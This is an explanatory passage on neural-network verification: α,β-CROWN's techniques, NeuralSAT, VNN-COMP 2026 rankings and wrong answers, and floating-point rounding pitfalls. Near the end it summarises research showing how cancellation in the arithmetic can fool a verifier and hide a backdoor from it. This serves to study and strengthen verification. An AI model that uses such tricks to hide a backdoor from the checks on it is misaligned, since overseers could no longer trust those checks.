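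The β in α,β-CROWN accounts for the conditions that splits add, such as "neuron 1 is on". Backward substitution ends with a linear function over the ball, and the closed formula for its minimum leaves these conditions out. Suppose the function is x on the interval [−1, 1] and a split has added the condition x ≥ 0. Without the condition, the minimum is −1. Subtracting βx, where β ≥ 0, can only lower the function where x ≥ 0, so the minimum of x − βx over the whole interval is a valid lower bound on x where the condition holds. With β = 1 this bound is 0, which is the exact minimum under the condition. α,β-CROWN has one such multiplier per split and optimises them along with the slopes.

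Cutting planes are extra inequalities that hold for every real input but exclude some of the relaxation's false solutions. In the two-neuron example, one can add

u₁ + u₂ ≤ 3 − a₁ − a₂.

If both neurons are on, the right side is 1, and v₁ + v₂ never exceeds 1. If one is on, the right side is 2, the largest value of either output. If neither is on, the left side is 0. The relaxed solution violates the inequality, because its outputs add up to 2.8 while the right side is 1.6. Since each uᵢ is at most 2aᵢ, their sum is also at most 2(a₁ + a₂). Together, the two limits keep the sum at or below 2, so the first bound becomes 0.6 and no split is needed.

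The difficulty is finding good cuts. GCP-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN, allows general cuts to be used in backward substitution. Another component, BICCOS, derives cuts from the results of the search. For example, if the solver has shown that no misclassified input has neuron 3 on and neuron 7 off, then a₃ ≤ a₇ holds for every misclassified input, and this inequality can tighten the bounds in other parts of the tree.

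The 2025 version added Clip-and-Verify, which uses each split to shrink the input box and the ranges of other neurons. In the example, neuron 1 is on only if −x₁ − 1.5x₂ ≥ 0.5. Since x₁ is at least −1, this requires x₂ ≤ 1/3. On the smaller box, v₂ is at most 1 instead of 2, and the triangle's upper constraint for neuron 2 becomes u₂ ≤ (v₂ + 3)/4. The bound for "neuron 1 on" rises from −0.2 to 0.1, so the solver can discard this part without splitting on neuron 2. Its developers report that the method cut the problem size and total running time by more than half on a set of control problems.

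For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also passes the mixed-integer program, with its own tight bounds for l and h, to a commercial solver.

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, treats each neuron's state as a true-or-false variable and borrows clause learning from programs that solve logical formulas. One component picks neuron states and another computes bounds for that choice. If the bounds rule out a misclassified input under those states, the solver has a conflict. If it had fixed ten neurons but the conflict depended on only two, it records a clause that forbids those two states together everywhere in the search. NeuralSAT's developers emphasise that, unlike many other verifiers, it needs no tuning for each type of problem.

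### Results of the 2026 competition

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives every tool the same instances and computers of equal cost. Each instance is one network with one property, and the tool must either prove the property or find a violation within a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94%.

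The table shows a selection. The time limits for CORA, the two-input networks and VGG16 are averages.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input region | Instances | Time limit | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | boxes, 5 inputs | 186 | 116 s | 100% | 98.4% |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | boxes, 30 inputs | 1,080 | 20 s | 100% | 89.2% |
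| SAT ReLU, encoded 3-SAT formulas | 100–35,000 | radius 1/2, 2–100 inputs | 100 | 100 s | 100% | 100% |
| TLL, two-input lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | radius 2, 2 inputs | 32 | 600 s | 100% | 100% |
| CORA, small images | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 inputs | 180 | 30 s | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 inputs | 200 | 100 s | 80.0% | 68.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 inputs | 200 | 100 s | 88.5% | 68.0% |
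| VGG16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 altered pixel values | 18 | 1,200 s | 100% | 83.3% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | radius 1/255, 3,072 inputs | 200 | 100 s | 61.5% | 31.5% |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of difficulty. The solvers easily handled two-input networks with up to 67 million parameters but left many instances undecided on transformers with fewer than 80,000. Those transformers contain nonlinear functions besides the ReLU, which makes their relaxations looser.

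When Katz and colleagues first checked the ACAS Xu properties, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The methods have since improved enough that three tools now decide each of the 186 instances within two minutes.

Splitting accounts for much of that. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, runs a gradient attack and then bound propagation, with no splitting. It proved only 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold, but 120 of 121 on a malware benchmark, so splitting was almost unnecessary there.

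The SAT ReLU benchmark uses the kind of network found in the NP-hardness proofs, with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved every instance. This doesn't conflict with the theory, which doesn't cover random formulas of this size. Another benchmark uses ReluSplitter, a program that turns stable neurons into unstable ones without changing the function the network computes. α,β-CROWN decided all 120 of its instances and NeuralSAT decided 108.

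For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that simple bound propagation could already verify, so the percentages for these data sets are shares of the harder images that remained, not of all test images. Of the 208 instances that α,β-CROWN left undecided in the regular track, 77 involved the transformers and 63 involved these two data sets.

In initial tests for a new benchmark on certified training, α,β-CROWN ran on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, or 5%. The timeout rate was 14.3% for a wide CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, but 1.3% for the same design trained and tested at 8/255.

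These timeouts can make it unclear which of two networks is more robust. At radius 2/255, α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% of the images for the narrower network and 60.3% for the wider one. If every image that timed out were robust, the figures would be 72.6% and 74.6%, so the wider network could be the more robust one. The competition used 60 of the tasks, chosen to include many slow ones, with an average time limit of six minutes. α,β-CROWN decided 38 of them and NeuralSAT decided 20.

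### Rankings and wrong answers

Each benchmark is worth up to 100 points, so the maximum for the 24 benchmarks in the regular track is 2,400.

| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Score in 2026 | Instances decided in 2026 | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2 | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
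| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |

Vibecheck, the newcomer in second place, comes from Stony Brook University. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it combines most of the techniques described above.

NeuralSAT fell to fourth place because of its wrong answers. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one earns 10, so 86 errors on safeNLP and eight on SoundnessBench left it with no points on either benchmark. If it had left those 94 instances undecided, it would have come third. PyRAT ran on a computer without a GPU in 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026.

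The error counts include violations that a tool reported without a valid input to support them. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 such errors because of a bug in the code that writes out the inputs.

Claims that a property holds get much less scrutiny, since only a violation found by another tool can refute them. SobolBox samples inputs, refines the most extreme outputs by local search and reports "safe" if nothing it finds breaks the property. Its developer acknowledges that this is not a proof. It still earned full marks on an aircraft taxiing benchmark, where it reported 59 properties as safe and one as violated, because a correct guess scores as much as a proof.

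A result from ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, deserves particular caution for the same reason. ACT reported all 200 transformer instances as safe, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123 safe. The benchmark's designers had already removed most images for which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues list requiring tools to supply proofs that others can check as a long-term goal.

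### How large a network can be

VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN decided all 18 of its instances. But some of these instances vary only one pixel, and an input region with so few dimensions probably leaves most neurons stable. Ladner and colleagues do not give the radii for the other instances, so we cannot tell from this result whether solvers can handle VGG16 on balls as large as those used for smaller classifiers.

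Large language models are far larger than the networks in the competition. Kimi K2, an openly available model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16. The competition's transformers have two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification feasible. Even at that size, most solvers left a large share of the instances undecided.

Language models are hard to verify not only because of their size but also because their inputs are words rather than pixel values, and a box of numbers around a sentence is hard to interpret. The safeNLP benchmark partly avoids this second problem by using a language model to turn sentences into vectors and verifying only a small classifier that takes 30 numbers as input. The boxes enclose the vectors of reworded sentences, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced those vectors.

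### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

The encoding and bounds above assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. A property proved for the mathematical function can therefore fail for the running program.

A network with one input x and one neuron in each of two hidden layers is enough to show this. It computes

u = ReLU(x + 2²⁵)

w = ReLU(u − 2²⁵)

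and its margin is w − 0.4. Take the ball of radius 0.25 around 0.75, so x lies between 0.5 and 1. In exact arithmetic the large constants cancel and w equals x. Both neurons are stable, and the worst margin is 0.1, so the network is robust.

A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so just above 2²⁵ (about 34 million) it can represent only every fourth whole number. The computer therefore rounds x + 2²⁵ to 2²⁵ for every x in the ball. Then w is 0, the margin is −0.4, and the network as run on the computer misclassifies the entire ball.

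Zombori and colleagues (2021) turned this kind of cancellation into an attack in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*. They built networks whose true robustness differed radically from what the solver of Tjeng and colleagues computed, and they showed that the attack could hide a backdoor from the solver. Tiny random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but they expected others to be possible.

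Trained networks rarely contain such extreme weights, and their rounding errors are usually tiny, but these errors can still change the answer when the worst margin is close to zero. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They adjusted the brightness of an image until the same solver could only just prove the network robust around it, then found inputs inside the ball that the network misclassified when run.

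A verifier can guard against its own rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. To cover the network's rounding too, it must allow for an error at each operation. If it proves a worst margin of at least 0.001 in exact arithmetic and the network's total rounding error in the margin is below 0.001, the proof also holds for the network as it runs. But solvers normally stop as soon as the bound is above zero, so the margin they prove may be too small to cover this error. PyRAT's developers promise bounds that account for floating-point rounding on a CPU but not on a GPU. α,β-CROWN computes in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

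The result also depends on the order of operations. In the example, adding x to 2²⁵ and then subtracting 2²⁵ gives 0, while subtracting the constants first gives x. Programs and processors may add the terms of a sum in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different outputs on two machines.

This forced the competition to change its rules in 2026. Earlier editions accepted a violation that met the conditions to within a small tolerance. Two contradictory answers could therefore both count as correct, because one tool might prove that a margin never drops below zero while another supplied an input that was misclassified only within the tolerance. A violating input must now lie exactly inside the permitted region, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of one program. If the output misses the violation by no more than 0.0001, they do not penalise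 the tool or count the input as evidence against a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this program also rounds, so borderline cases can still depend on how the network is run.

The alternative is to verify the program that performs the arithmetic, so that the proof covers the rounding in that code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 verification problems in plain C covering activation functions, single layers and whole networks, and uses it to test eight general-purpose software verifiers. The largest network in the set has 170,000 parameters, less than an eight-hundredth of the size of VGG16.
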